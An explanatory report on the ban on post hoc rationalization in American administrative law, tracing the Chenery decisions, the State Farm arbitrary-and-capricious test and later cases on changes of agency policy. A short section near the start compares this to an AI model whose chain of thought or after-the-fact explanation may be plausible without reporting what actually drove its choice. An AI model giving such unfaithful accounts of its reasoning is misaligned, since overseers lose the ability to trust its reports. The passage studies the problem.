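# Judging Decisions by Their Stated Reasons: The Ban on Post Hoc Rationalization in Administrative Law and the Reasons AI Systems Give

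## What it means to judge a decision by its stated reasons

In American administrative law, a court reviewing a federal agency's discretionary decision may uphold it only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. Lawyers call a reason offered later to defend the decision a post hoc rationalization, and the court must disregard it. This rule is usually called the Chenery rule, after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a dispute over stock in a utility holding company.

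Suppose a company applies to a federal agency for a permit to build a dock on a river. The agency refuses, and the only reason it gives is that the dock would destroy a bed of protected mussels. The company sues and points out that the agency's own survey found no mussels near the site. The government's lawyer realizes he can't defend the agency's reason, so he argues instead that the dock would stick out into the shipping channel and barges would hit it. The danger is serious, and a chart in the agency's file proves it. The judge still may not uphold the refusal because of the barges, since the agency did not refuse the permit for that reason. Congress gave the choice of whether to do so to the agency, and neither the lawyer nor the judge can make it on the agency's behalf.

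### Agencies and the Administrative Procedure Act

In this report, an agency is a federal executive body that Congress has given power to make rules or decide cases. Examples include the Environmental Protection Agency and the Social Security Administration, which decides who receives disability benefits. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies act and how courts review them. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes the APA as the first government-wide attempt to systematize what agencies do, after their rapid growth under the New Deal.

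Agencies act mainly by making rules and by deciding particular cases. Rules look to the future and implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. The APA calls deciding a particular case adjudication, and the result is an order. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, licensing is part of adjudication and a permit is a license, so the letter about the dock is an order.

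Either way, the agency normally has to give its reasons in writing. To make a rule, it publishes a notice of its proposal in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette), takes written comments from anyone interested, considers them, and includes in the final rule what the U.S. Code calls a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. In practice a short statement is risky, because courts expect the agency to answer every significant comment. In 2024 the Supreme Court put a Clean Air Act rule on hold because it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one such comment adequately. Some rules are exempt from this procedure. For instance, an agency can skip it if it finds good cause, but it must then include that finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule.

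When an agency decides a case after a trial-type hearing, the U.S. Code requires it to state its "findings and conclusions, and the reasons or basis therefor" on every material issue. Agencies handle most permit applications less formally. But USLegal's *Notice and Grounds for License Denials* explains that an agency that denies a written application must still send a brief statement of its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. So by the time anyone sues, a document usually records the agency's contemporaneous reasons, meaning the ones it stated when it decided.

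Under the review provisions of the U.S. Code, the court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not ..." According to the Congressional Research Service, this review is narrow, and the court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. Under the standard the Supreme Court set out in the State Farm case of 1983, the court asks whether the agency looked at the relevant data and connected its findings to its choice. An agency that reverses its own policy has to give a reasoned explanation for the change, but it does not have to show that the new policy is better than the old one. A judge may therefore uphold a decision he or she thinks is foolish, or strike down a wise one because the agency explained it badly.

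This applies to choices that the law leaves to the agency, but courts decide for themselves what a statute means. Since 2024, they no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because the statute is ambiguous.

### The record, remand and vacatur

A reviewing court normally works from the administrative record, the material that was before the agency when it decided, and does not hear witnesses or collect its own evidence. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had refused a charter to a group of applicants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court should review the existing record and had no authority to hold a fresh hearing on the application. If necessary, the trial court could take affidavits or testimony that amplified the Comptroller's reason. Giving a fuller account of an old reason differs from supplying a new one, but the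 two can be hard to tell apart, and the Court had to return to the distinction in *DHS v. Regents* (2020).

Two years before Camp, in *Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Secretary of Transportation's approval of a highway through a city park. The Secretary's reasons had reached the lower courts in affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Court found the affidavits an inadequate basis for review and sent the case back for a review of everything that was before the Secretary when he decided.

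The government's lawyer cannot defend a decision with just any fact in the record. A fact becomes a reason for the decision only if someone with authority relies on it. The court can look at the shipping chart because it was in the agency's file, but nobody at the agency relied on the chart.

When an agency's reasons fail, the court usually remands the matter, sending it back for the agency to explain its decision or decide again. The agency is free to reach the same result on better grounds, as happened in Chenery. When the case returned in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the Securities and Exchange Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result," and this time the Court let the order stand. Likewise, the agency may take back the dock company's application, look at the chart and refuse the permit because of the barges, and a court could well uphold that refusal.

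The court may also cancel the decision, which lawyers call vacatur. Cancelling the refusal of a permit changes little, since the application is only pending again, but cancelling a rule can change a great deal. *Vacatur of Rules Under the Administrative Procedure Act* contrasts vacatur with an injunction, an order that tells a party what it may not do. Vacatur removes the legal force of the rule itself, so the rule no longer binds anyone, including people who never sued. Courts can limit the disruption by remanding without vacatur, which leaves the rule in effect while the agency repairs its explanation. *Fixing the Fix* (2025), a law review note that objects to this practice, reports that vacatur is still the default for rules that fail under the APA.

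There is a dispute over whether the APA allows vacatur at all. The statute uses the phrase "set aside," and in 2022 the solicitor general, who argues for the federal government in the Supreme Court, contended that a court may set a rule aside only as it applies to the parties in the case. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) notes that this position ran against decades of practice and that Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical." The question has become more pressing since Trump v. CASA (2025), in which the Supreme Court curbed injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit. Payne and Canaparo (2026) expect vacatur to replace much of the relief those injunctions provided.

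### Trial courts and legislatures

Courts are more lenient with other decision-makers. Suppose a trial judge dismisses a lawsuit because the plaintiff filed it too late. If the appeals court thinks the suit was on time but the contract plainly bars the claim, it will still affirm. It may do so on any ground the record supports, even if the trial judge, in the words the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in Chenery, "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason." The practical justification is that the appeals court can decide the legal point itself, so sending the case back would only produce the same judgment with a different opinion.

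The Court then pointed to a familiar exception. If the judgment depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, the appeals court cannot find the fact itself, however obvious it looks. The Court applied the same reasoning to agencies. If an order is valid only as a policy judgment that Congress entrusted to the agency, and the agency has not made that judgment, a court that made it would be taking over the agency's role.

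Courts are even more lenient with legislatures. They usually review constitutional challenges to ordinary economic or social laws under the rational-basis test, which upholds a law if it is rationally related to any conceivable legitimate purpose, even one the legislature never stated or thought of. If Congress itself had banned docks on that stretch of river, the argument about the barges would have been enough to uphold the ban, even if every member who spoke in the debate had talked only about mussels. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts may uphold statutes and lower-court judgments on grounds their makers never gave, but may not do the same for agency decisions.

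On the account the Court gave in 1943, the ban rests on who has the authority to make the choice. It does not assume that late reasons are false, or that a decision made for a bad reason must be a bad decision. Courts routinely accept late reasons when they review a statute or a trial judgment. The ban's basis in authority is a reason for caution about extending it to settings where Congress has delegated none.

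### Three questions about a reason

We can ask at least three questions about a stated reason: whether the decision-maker gave it at the time, whether it is good enough to support the decision, and whether the decision-maker actually acted on it. In an ordinary honest refusal, the answer to all three is yes, so the questions are easy to confuse. But the answers would differ if the official in the dock story had forty applications to clear before the end of the fiscal year and refused the ones with the thickest files.

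The reason about the mussels passes only the first question. She gave it herself, in the letter, on the day she refused. But the agency's own survey contradicts it, and it did not influence her, because she had already made up her mind when she pasted the paragraph in from an earlier refusal.

The argument about barges is good enough, since a hazard to shipping is a sound reason to keep a dock out of a channel. It fails on the other two counts because no one thought of it until the government's lawyer went through the file.

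The backlog did drive the decision, but she never told the applicant about it and mentioned it only in an email to a colleague. It also could not justify the decision, because the size of a backlog has no bearing on whether a dock should be allowed.

Courts do not give these questions equal attention. They ask the first under the Chenery rule and the second under the State Farm test. They are much more reluctant to ask the third, and ordinarily will not look behind the record for an official's real motive without a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. In the dock case, a court would reject the mussel rationale because the survey contradicts it, and might never learn about the backlog. If the survey had found mussels, the court could easily have upheld the refusal, even though mussels had nothing to do with the official's decision.

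### Reasons from an AI model

The same questions arise when an AI model has to interpret an instruction. Suppose a user gives a language model access to a company's files and tells it to delete the old reports. "Old" might mean written before this year or replaced by a newer version, and the two readings pick out different files. The model chooses one reading and deletes the files that fit it. It can give reasons for that reading at two points. Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The user can also ask the model afterwards why it deleted those files, and the model then writes an after-the-fact explanation. In timing, the chain of thought resembles the agency's letter, and the after-the-fact explanation resembles the lawyer's argument in court.

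For models, though, the third question is the most pressing. A stated reason is plausible if a reader would accept it as a sensible ground for the answer, and faithful if it reports what drove the answer. Suppose the model explains that it deleted everything from before this year because a retention policy in the same folder allowed it. That reason is plausible. But if we remove the policy, run the task again, and the model deletes the same files, we have good evidence that the policy did not drive the choice. This is not proof, since the model may have had a second ground that was sufficient by itself. A chain of thought is open to the same doubt as a later explanation. Although it appears before the answer, the answer may already be fixed inside the model before the first line of reasoning is written, much as the official had decided about the dock before she pasted in the paragraph about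 the mussels.

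## The Chenery rule: only the agency's own reasons, given at the time

The dispute behind the Chenery rule began under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which Congress passed to simplify companies that owned chains of utilities. These companies had to reorganize, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could approve a reorganization plan only if it was "fair and equitable" and not harmful to investors, consumers or the public.

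Federal Water Service Corporation was one of them, with subsidiaries in thirteen states and one foreign country. Christopher Chenery and his fellow managers controlled it through a special class of common stock, and their first three plans gave that class a share in the new company. The SEC objected and, according to Lawson and Postell (2023) in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, made clear that essentially all of the new company had to go to the preferred stockholders. Preferred stockholders have first claim on a company's dividends, and Federal owed them a great deal in unpaid dividends.

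So while their plans were before the SEC, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares on the open market and reported the purchases. Under the fourth plan, which Federal filed in March 1940, those shares would have become more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million after the reorganization. They said frankly that they wanted to protect their interests in the company, since another buyer was also acquiring the stock and threatened their control.

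The SEC found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. It still refused to let them exchange their preferred shares for stock in the new company, as the other preferred stockholders could. The managers had to give up their shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest.

### The 1943 decision

The SEC defended this order by saying that it was only applying principles the courts had already announced. Managers are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to put someone else's interests ahead of their own, and courts had long barred trustees from trading in the property they looked after. The SEC reasoned that the same principle barred managers from buying their company's stock during a reorganization, even honestly and at a fair price.

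In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter reviewed the precedents and found that they didn't support the SEC's order. Some dealt with trustees in the strict sense, and another with a controlling stockholder's scheme to cheat creditors. The SEC's lawyers conceded that no court had barred officers from buying their company's stock merely because they were officers.

But the lawyers also argued that managers hold a strategic position in a reorganization, because they start it and largely control its timing, so a strict ban might be sensible even when nobody can show that a particular purchase was unfair. They added that the SEC had studied many reorganizations and was well placed to judge. Frankfurter agreed that Congress had given the SEC power to set stricter standards than the courts had, and that some abuses may be so subtle that only a flat prohibition will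 catch them. But the SEC had not used that power. In its opinion, it had expressly disclaimed any intention of going beyond the judges' standards, and the Court would measure the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done."

The Court therefore could not uphold the order on legal grounds, because courts decide what the precedents mean and the SEC had misread them. It also could not uphold the order as a policy judgment, because the SEC had not made one and the Court had no authority to make one for it.

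Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, thought the SEC had made the judgment. It had formally found that the plan would be "detrimental to the interests of investors," which is close to the language of the statute, and its members had naturally drawn on their experience in doing so. In Black's view, the majority was only asking for more words, and the SEC could now change the form of its decision and carry on. The majority looked at the reasoning behind the statutory phrase and found only the precedents. In a letter to Justice Stanley Reed, who sided with Black, Frankfurter (1943) asked where the SEC had found that the managers profited by taking advantage of their position. According to Lawson and Postell, Justice Robert Jackson also wrote to Reed, saying he would have voted for the SEC if its opinion contained anything "that can be tortured into a finding" that the managers had used inside information.

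The vote was 4–3. Chief Justice Stone and Justices Roberts and Jackson joined Frankfurter, while Reed and Murphy joined Black. Justice Douglas, who had chaired the SEC during the proceedings, took no part, and one seat was vacant. Some reference works give the vote as 5–3 because they count Wiley Rutledge in the majority, but he took his seat two weeks after the decision.

### The 1947 decision

The case went back to the SEC. The appeals court's later opinion, *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, records that the SEC heard no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945. But it gave different reasons, which developed the argument its lawyers had made too late, in 1943. The SEC reasoned that managers run the company's accounts and dividend policy, draw up the reorganization plan, and may learn early what the SEC thinks of it. If they are also buying stock, they have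 a motive to use those powers to keep the price low. The SEC accepted that these managers had acted in good faith but concluded that this made no difference, because in such cases it would be practically impossible to prove whether anyone had been harmed.

The appeals court struck the order down again, reading the 1943 opinion to mean that the SEC could outlaw such purchases only through a general rule. Frankfurter had hinted at something like this. In a letter to Chief Justice Stone, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that a general rule would have created "a totally different situation," but said he preferred to convey the point "by innuendo" because the SEC might take an explicit statement as an invitation to issue such a rule.

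The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and let the order stand. Justice Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, now called the ban on upholding an order on grounds the agency had not given "a simple but fundamental rule." He added that the agency must state its grounds clearly, so that a court does not have "to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action." The new order did that. The Court could accept the argument about the managers' conflict of interest in 1947 because the SEC had adopted it as its own reason in a new decision.

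This time the vote was 5–2, but only four justices signed the opinion: Murphy, Black, Reed and Rutledge. Justice Burton agreed only with the result. Chief Justice Vinson and Justice Douglas took no part, and Frankfurter and Jackson dissented.

Jackson wrote that the order, the evidence and the statute were the same as before, but the Court's membership had changed. He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted." He argued that judicial review would become a "hopeless formality" if courts deferred whenever an agency invoked its experience.

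His main complaint, though, was that no law had forbidden the purchases when the managers made them. Lawson and Postell share that complaint but still accept the 1943 rule about reasons. They attack the idea that an agency may freely invent a standard while deciding a single case.

They also report that Chenery went to court again and lost again in 1951. He claimed then that the SEC had since rejected the principle it used against him and had never applied it in a later reorganization. If he was right, the SEC may have adopted the principle in its 1945 order partly to keep a result it had already reached, or it may simply have changed its mind later. The Court did not ask in 1947 whether the principle came before the result, because the rule requires the agency to state an adequate ground but does not require anyone to check when the agency arrived at it.

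### Applying the rule

The two decisions give a reviewing court a procedure to follow:

1. Identify the decision under review. Its date separates the reasons that count from the ones that came too late.
2. Identify who had the power to make it. The rule protects choices that Congress left to the agency, so it has little work to do where the law dictates the result.
3. Collect the grounds which that body stated when it decided. If they are too vague to assess, the decision fails at this point.
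4. Set aside every other ground, including those that the government's lawyers offer and those that occur to the judges.
5. Ask whether the remaining grounds support the decision. If they do, uphold it, and if they don't, send it back.

The best-known statement of the fourth step comes from *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), where the Supreme Court said that judges "may not accept appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action." Appellate counsel are the lawyers who argue the appeal. In *DHS v. Regents*, the Court took up the harder question of whether the agency's own officials may add to their explanation later.

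A recent case shows how little a court can need to decide an appeal this way. In 2009 a surgeon resigned while a New York hospital was investigating him over an appendectomy. The hospital reported him to the National Practitioner Data Bank, where the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps doctors' professional records. He spent years trying to have the report removed. In December 2023 he asked HHS to reconsider and sent it documents he had obtained in a lawsuit against the hospital. HHS replied that he was "not eligible for additional administrative review of the Report."

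When the doctor sued, HHS argued that it had examined his documents and turned him down because they did not justify reopening the case. In *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Oldham (2026) refused to consider this argument because the decision under review was HHS's reply, which gave only the reason that the doctor was ineligible. That reason contradicted HHS's own guidebook, in which the agency promised that a request like his would lead to either an affirmance of the earlier decision or a revised one. The appeals court reversed the dismissal of his Administrative Procedure Act claim and sent the case back to the trial court. Judge Haynes, dissenting in part, would have let the trial court consider the arguments first, because the doctor had no lawyer there.

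HHS's later account might have been true. Somebody at the department may have read every page the doctor sent and found nothing new. But HHS had given the doctor a different reason, and it raised the new one too late, so the court never considered whether the new one was the actual reason for the decision.

In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the new reasoning came from the appeals court judges. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises banks, had removed the former chief executive of a Michigan bank from office for mismanaging a loan relationship, barred him from banking and fined him $125,000. The appeals court found that the FDIC had made two legal errors, but it reviewed the record itself, concluded that the evidence still supported the sanctions, and upheld them. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument, in an unsigned opinion that The Volokh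 Conspiracy's *Summary Reversal of Sixth Circuit in Calcutt v. FDIC Reaffirms the Importance* quotes at length. It held that the appeals court should have sent the case back to the FDIC once it found the errors. The solicitor general, who represented the FDIC, agreed, even though the FDIC had won in the appeals court.

### Why late reasons do not count

The Court's 1943 justification, that the choice belongs to the agency, fits Calcutt well. Congress let the FDIC decide whether to sanction a banker and how severely, so a court that decides for itself that the sanctions are deserved is making the FDIC's decision for it.

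It fits the doctor's case less well, because HHS's lawyers were speaking for HHS. Suppose the Secretary had read their brief and signed a note agreeing with every word. The official whom Congress put in charge would then have adopted the new ground, and no judge or lawyer would be making his choice for him. If the ground is still too late, we need another reason why he had to state it when he decided.

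Stack looks for that reason in the Constitution. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not simply hand its lawmaking power to someone else. Courts now enforce the doctrine by asking whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow in the statute. Stack argues that the doctrine also contains a neglected condition concerning the agency, which is that the delegation is valid only if the agency has to state its grounds when it invokes the power. On this account, an agency that acts first and finds its reasons during the lawsuit has used the power without meeting that condition. Stack notes that the argument would also require the President to state his grounds when he acts under a power that a statute gives him.

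This would explain why timing matters, but it reads a lot into the 1943 opinion. Frankfurter relied on the division of labor Congress had set up and on the needs of judicial review, since a court can't review a decision without knowing its basis. He did not invoke the nondelegation doctrine. The law review article *Chenery Unmasked*, which is critical of the rule, takes the opposite view from Stack. It argues that judges created the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, that the Constitution does not require it, and that judges are free to change it.

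Another justification, which Stack also uses, is accountability. An agency head answers to the President and to Congress, and a lawyer who writes a brief two years later does not answer to them in the same way. If the lawyer's reasons counted, an agency could announce a decision on popular grounds and defend it in court on grounds that no senior official would want to sign. The rule makes the accountable official adopt the reason in public, but doesn't require the official to think of it or even read it carefully. Staff draft most long explanations, and a one-line refusal may be a form letter. The official in the dock story complied with the rule by pasting in a paragraph from an old refusal.

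The practical argument for the rule is that agencies decide better when they know that nobody can replace a bad explanation later. An official who has to write down why a dock would harm the mussels may check the survey and find that there are no mussels. This argument seems plausible, and if it's right, the rule also improves decisions that never reach a federal court, which are most agency decisions in individual cases. But an agency can also respond defensively, by putting every ground its lawyers can think of in the original decision. Black foresaw something similar in 1943, when he warned that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in a "quagmire of minutiae." The rule counts a list of ten reasons as contemporaneous if the lawyers supplied it the day before the decision, but not if they supplied it the day after.

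### Is a remand an empty ritual?

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it wastes time, since the agency can come back with a better explanation and reach the same result, as the SEC did. Chenery won in the Supreme Court in 1943, but after four more years of litigation his group was no better off. The appeals court in Calcutt likewise thought another round before the FDIC would be "an idle and useless formality."

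The Supreme Court answered that a court may skip the remand only when there is not "the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency would do. Its example was an agency that the law required to act as it did. If an agency has to deny an application, denying it for the wrong reason does no harm. The FDIC, by contrast, could have chosen a lighter sanction or none at all, and the choice depended on many facts about how much the banker was to blame.

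Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, studied how agency decisions fared in the federal courts of appeals. Their study is usually cited for finding that challengers obtained a major change in the agency's position after roughly 40 percent of remands. If that is right, remands are not an empty formality, and a court that assumed the agency would reach the same decision again would often be wrong.

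The number comes from cases decided decades ago and covers all remands, including those where the agency made some other kind of mistake. An agency that merely gave a poor reason can often lawfully reach the same result again, while one that misread a statute may not be able to, so the figure for pure Chenery remands could well be lower. An agency may also change its decision after a remand for reasons other than the court's criticism. Remands take time, and meanwhile a new administration may come in with other policies, or the agency may lose its funding for the work or turn to more urgent matters and never return to it. A company that wanted its permit benefits from the change whatever the cause, but the change is weak evidence that having to explain itself made the agency reconsider.

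The same figure also means that most challengers did not get a major change. For them, any benefit of the remand came from the new explanation. Once an agency states a principle in one case, the next applicant can try to hold the agency to it, and critics can compare what the agency said with what it later did. Chenery could complain that the SEC never used its principle again only because the Court had forced the SEC to state one, though this was little consolation to him because the Court still ruled against him.

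*Chenery Unmasked* accepts that the ban on late reasons often makes sense but argues that it shouldn't be absolute, because relying on a late reason is sometimes sensible. It says judges know this and quietly evade the rule, which leaves the law confused about when late reasons count. It quotes Judge Henry Friendly's remark that applying Chenery is "perhaps more art than science." The article would replace the ban with a "rule of reason," under which courts openly ask whether relying on the late reason is sensible in the case at hand.

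This has considerable merit when the new ground is strong, the facts are undisputed and the applicant has already waited ten years. If the rule is meant to make agencies behave responsibly, a court can weigh that benefit against the burden of another round and sometimes decide that it isn't worth it. Open exceptions would also be better than hidden ones. But someone has to decide when a late reason is good enough, and in a discretionary case the judge can do so only by predicting what the agency would choose or by choosing for it. The appeals court in Calcutt thought it was being sensible when it read the record, believed the sanctions were justified and saw no point in asking the FDIC again.

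The disagreement is about the rule's purpose. If judges adopted it to improve agencies' habits, they can relax it whenever enforcing it does more harm than good. But if it protects a choice that Congress gave to the agency, a court should make an exception only when the agency has no real choice left, however burdensome the remand. Calcutt follows the second view, at least where the agency has discretion over the outcome.

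## The State Farm test: what an adequate explanation must contain

Once a court has discarded the reasons that came too late, it has to decide whether the agency's original reasons are good enough. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, a case about seatbelts and airbags, Justice White (1983) set out the test that courts still use.

### The rule and its rescission

In 1966 Congress directed the Secretary of Transportation to issue safety standards for new cars, and the Secretary delegated the job to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Standard 208 at first required only seatbelts. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. It considered two kinds, airbags and automatic seatbelts that stay attached to the car door and close around the occupant.

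Over about 60 rulemaking notices, the department imposed a passive-restraint requirement, suspended it and imposed it again. The 1977 version covered large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by 1984, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. That year, NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries annually.

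In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA rescinded the requirement. It had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but they now planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent. Most of these belts were easy to detach, and owners could leave them detached permanently. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant increase in belt use. It didn't think such doubtful benefits justified a cost of about $1 billion, and it worried that drivers who had to pay for a useless device would turn against safety regulation in general. State Farm, an insurance company, and an insurers' association challenged the rescission.

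### Why the explanation failed

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to consider requiring airbags. If people would detach the belts, that was a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, and manufacturers could then have met the standard with airbags. NHTSA still believed that airbags worked, as it had said in its 1981 analysis, but its statement explaining the rescission never mentioned requiring them in every car.

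The lawyers defending the rescission argued, among other things, that airbags might be hard to install in small cars and that the public might dislike them. White refused to consider these arguments under the Chenery rule, because NHTSA had not made them. The Court also did not accept the manufacturers' preference for belts as a justification. It remarked that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost," and saw no reason why a company's choice of the less effective device should end the requirement.

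An agency does not have to discuss every conceivable alternative. White said NHTSA had to discuss this one because the existing standard allowed airbags and NHTSA had already found them effective.

The justices split 5–4 over detachable belts. NHTSA had said it could not reliably predict even a 5-point increase in belt use, although in the surveys it had, 34 percent of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with manual belts wore them, against 84 percent in Rabbits with automatic belts. NHTSA discounted this because the Rabbits had an interlock, which stopped the car from starting with the belt undone, and because the buyers were not typical drivers. The Court left that judgment to NHTSA, even though 1980 Chevettes, which had no interlock, also showed higher use with automatic belts, at 70 percent against 31. The objection about buyers still applied to the Chevettes, since people who choose a car with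 automatic belts may be unusually willing to wear them.

But the majority found a gap in the reasoning that did not depend on the surveys. A driver has to buckle a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, protects the driver on every later trip until someone detaches it again. NHTSA's own research had found that many people failed to wear belts because they forgot or found them a nuisance, and that between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore them some of the time. Automatic belts could plausibly turn these occasional users into regular ones. NHTSA was free to conclude otherwise, but it had to explain why rather than just invoke "substantial uncertainty."

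NHTSA had also dismissed nondetachable belts, which spool out so that the occupant can escape. It had grouped them with the unpopular interlock and cited people's fear of being trapped in a crash. Three years earlier, it had accepted General Motors' assurance that people could get out of such belts easily. The agency could change its mind about that too, but it had not explained the change.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four partial dissenters, agreed that NHTSA owed an explanation on airbags and nondetachable belts. On detachable belts, he thought it had done enough by predicting a small increase in use and finding that it wasn't worth the cost. He added that NHTSA's new view seemed to be related to the election of a president from another party. He called this "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its programs, as long as it stayed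 within the limits Congress had set.

Rehnquist was surely right that a new administration may care more about what a rule costs. But the majority objected to how NHTSA had answered a factual question, whether drivers would leave their belts attached, and an election provides no evidence about that.

The Court did not order the department to require airbags, and the department could have rescinded the rule again with a better explanation. Instead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, it adopted a new rule that would require passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in from September 1986. The remand thus led to a different result, unlike the remand in Chenery, after which the SEC reached the same result as before.

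### Four ways to fail

White listed four failures that will normally make a rule arbitrary and capricious:

1. The agency relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, imagines a statute that tells an agency to set clean-air standards for coal plants. If the agency chose its standards for their effect on water quality, a court could strike them down.
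2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary," and it refused to consider the cost. The Supreme Court held that the statute required it to.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. The letter refusing the dock fails here, because it relied on mussels that the agency's own survey hadn't found.
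4. Its explanation is too implausible to pass as a difference of opinion or a product of expertise. Suppose the letter had claimed that the dock would flood a town forty miles upstream. Nobody needs a survey to reject that.

These are failures of substance, and a court will forgive clumsy writing if it can follow how the agency got from the facts to the decision. But the test is stricter than the rational-basis test for statutes. The Transportation Department had argued that its rescission needed no more rationality than the Constitution requires of an act of Congress, and White rejected this in a footnote. So the government can't save an agency's rule by thinking of a purpose the rule might have served.

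### Changing course

The seatbelt case involved a reversal of policy, and lower courts disagreed about whether a reversal needs a better explanation than a new policy does. In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, Justice Scalia (2009) held that it generally doesn't.

An agency that changes its policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so, and it must have good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to persuade judges that those reasons are better than its old ones. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces a ban on indecent language on radio and television. For years the FCC tolerated a single, fleeting swearword. It abandoned that position in 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, and later found two awards shows on Fox indecent, although it imposed no penalty. The appeals court wanted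 a more substantial explanation because the FCC had changed its policy, but the Supreme Court reversed, 5–4.

The FCC had openly disavowed its earlier rulings. It explained that a swearword offends because of its sexual meaning even when the speaker uses it only for emphasis, that exempting single swearwords would encourage more of them, and that broadcasters could now bleep them out more easily. The FCC had no study showing that one swearword harms a child, but the Court did not ask for one because it was enough to know that children copy what they see.

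An agency must explain a change in policy more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old one. The U.S. Supreme Court based its decision in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016) on reliance. Federal law exempts certain salesmen, partsmen and mechanics at car dealerships from overtime pay. Since 1978 the Department of Labor had applied the exemption to service advisors, who sell repair and maintenance work. In 2011 it issued a regulation that excluded them.

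The department said it had carefully considered the comments and believed its interpretation was reasonable. It did not explain why the exemption should cover employees who sell cars but not employees who sell services. Dealers had designed their pay plans around the exemption for more than thirty years and could now face large claims for unpaid overtime, so the department had to explain more than it might have for a minor policy. The Court found that the department had given "almost no reasons at all." It therefore sent the case back for the appeals court to interpret the statute without giving the regulation controlling weight.

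The department could change its policy toward the dealers, but it had to explain why the change was worth upsetting arrangements that its earlier position had encouraged. In 2025, the Court again applied the duty to explain a change of policy, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Delta Air Lines, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2026) extends this scrutiny to an agency's methods. In 2016 the Transportation Department approved a joint venture between Delta and Aeroméxico and exempted it from antitrust law. The department withdrew the approval in 2025, complaining that the Mexican government had taken takeoff and landing slots from American airlines at Mexico City's main airport and banned all-cargo carriers there, and that both measures favored Delta and Aeroméxico.

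The appeals court vacated the withdrawal in August 2026. In 2016 the department had analyzed the whole U.S.–Mexico market and 1,687 pairs of cities within it. In 2025 it focused on one airport, which accounts for 21 percent of flights between the two countries, and didn't explain why its nine-year-old analysis of the rest of the market was still accurate.

The department had also treated similar ventures differently. It said a venture could keep its approval only if the foreign government complied with an "open skies" agreement, which lets airlines choose their routes and how often they fly. Yet it had approved two ventures at Tokyo's Haneda airport, which the agreement with Japan partly exempts. The department replied that Japan had cooperated and that competition at Haneda had improved. The court thought this reply didn't address the inconsistency, because the department had called open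 skies "necessary" for one venture but had not required it for the others.

Judge Rosenbaum agreed with her colleagues about Haneda but not about the market analysis. All the majority's examples of past practice were applications for new ventures, which an agency has to study from scratch. She argued that an agency that has monitored a venture for nine years can reasonably concentrate on the problem it identified at the start. This is a good reason to expect a narrower study when an agency withdraws approval, but it does not explain why trouble at one airport should outweigh whatever was happening on the other 79 percent of flights.

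On Haneda, the department's wording hurt its case. Rosenbaum observed that open skies was "strongly preferred" but evidently not necessary. If the department had said that and explained why Mexico's conduct was worse than Japan's, it might have won on this ground with the same facts and policy.

### How strict is the test?

In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court summarized the test as requiring that agency action be "reasonable and reasonably explained." The FCC had relaxed its limits on how many media outlets one company may own in a local market. Critics feared that fewer women and minorities would own stations. The data were thin, but the FCC had asked the public for better evidence, received none suggesting that the change would do harm, and predicted that it probably would not. The Court upheld the decision unanimously. Agencies often have to act on poor data,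 and the FCC had dealt openly with the data it had. In *State Farm*, NHTSA's data were also poor, but the agency had ignored an obvious implication of its own surveys.

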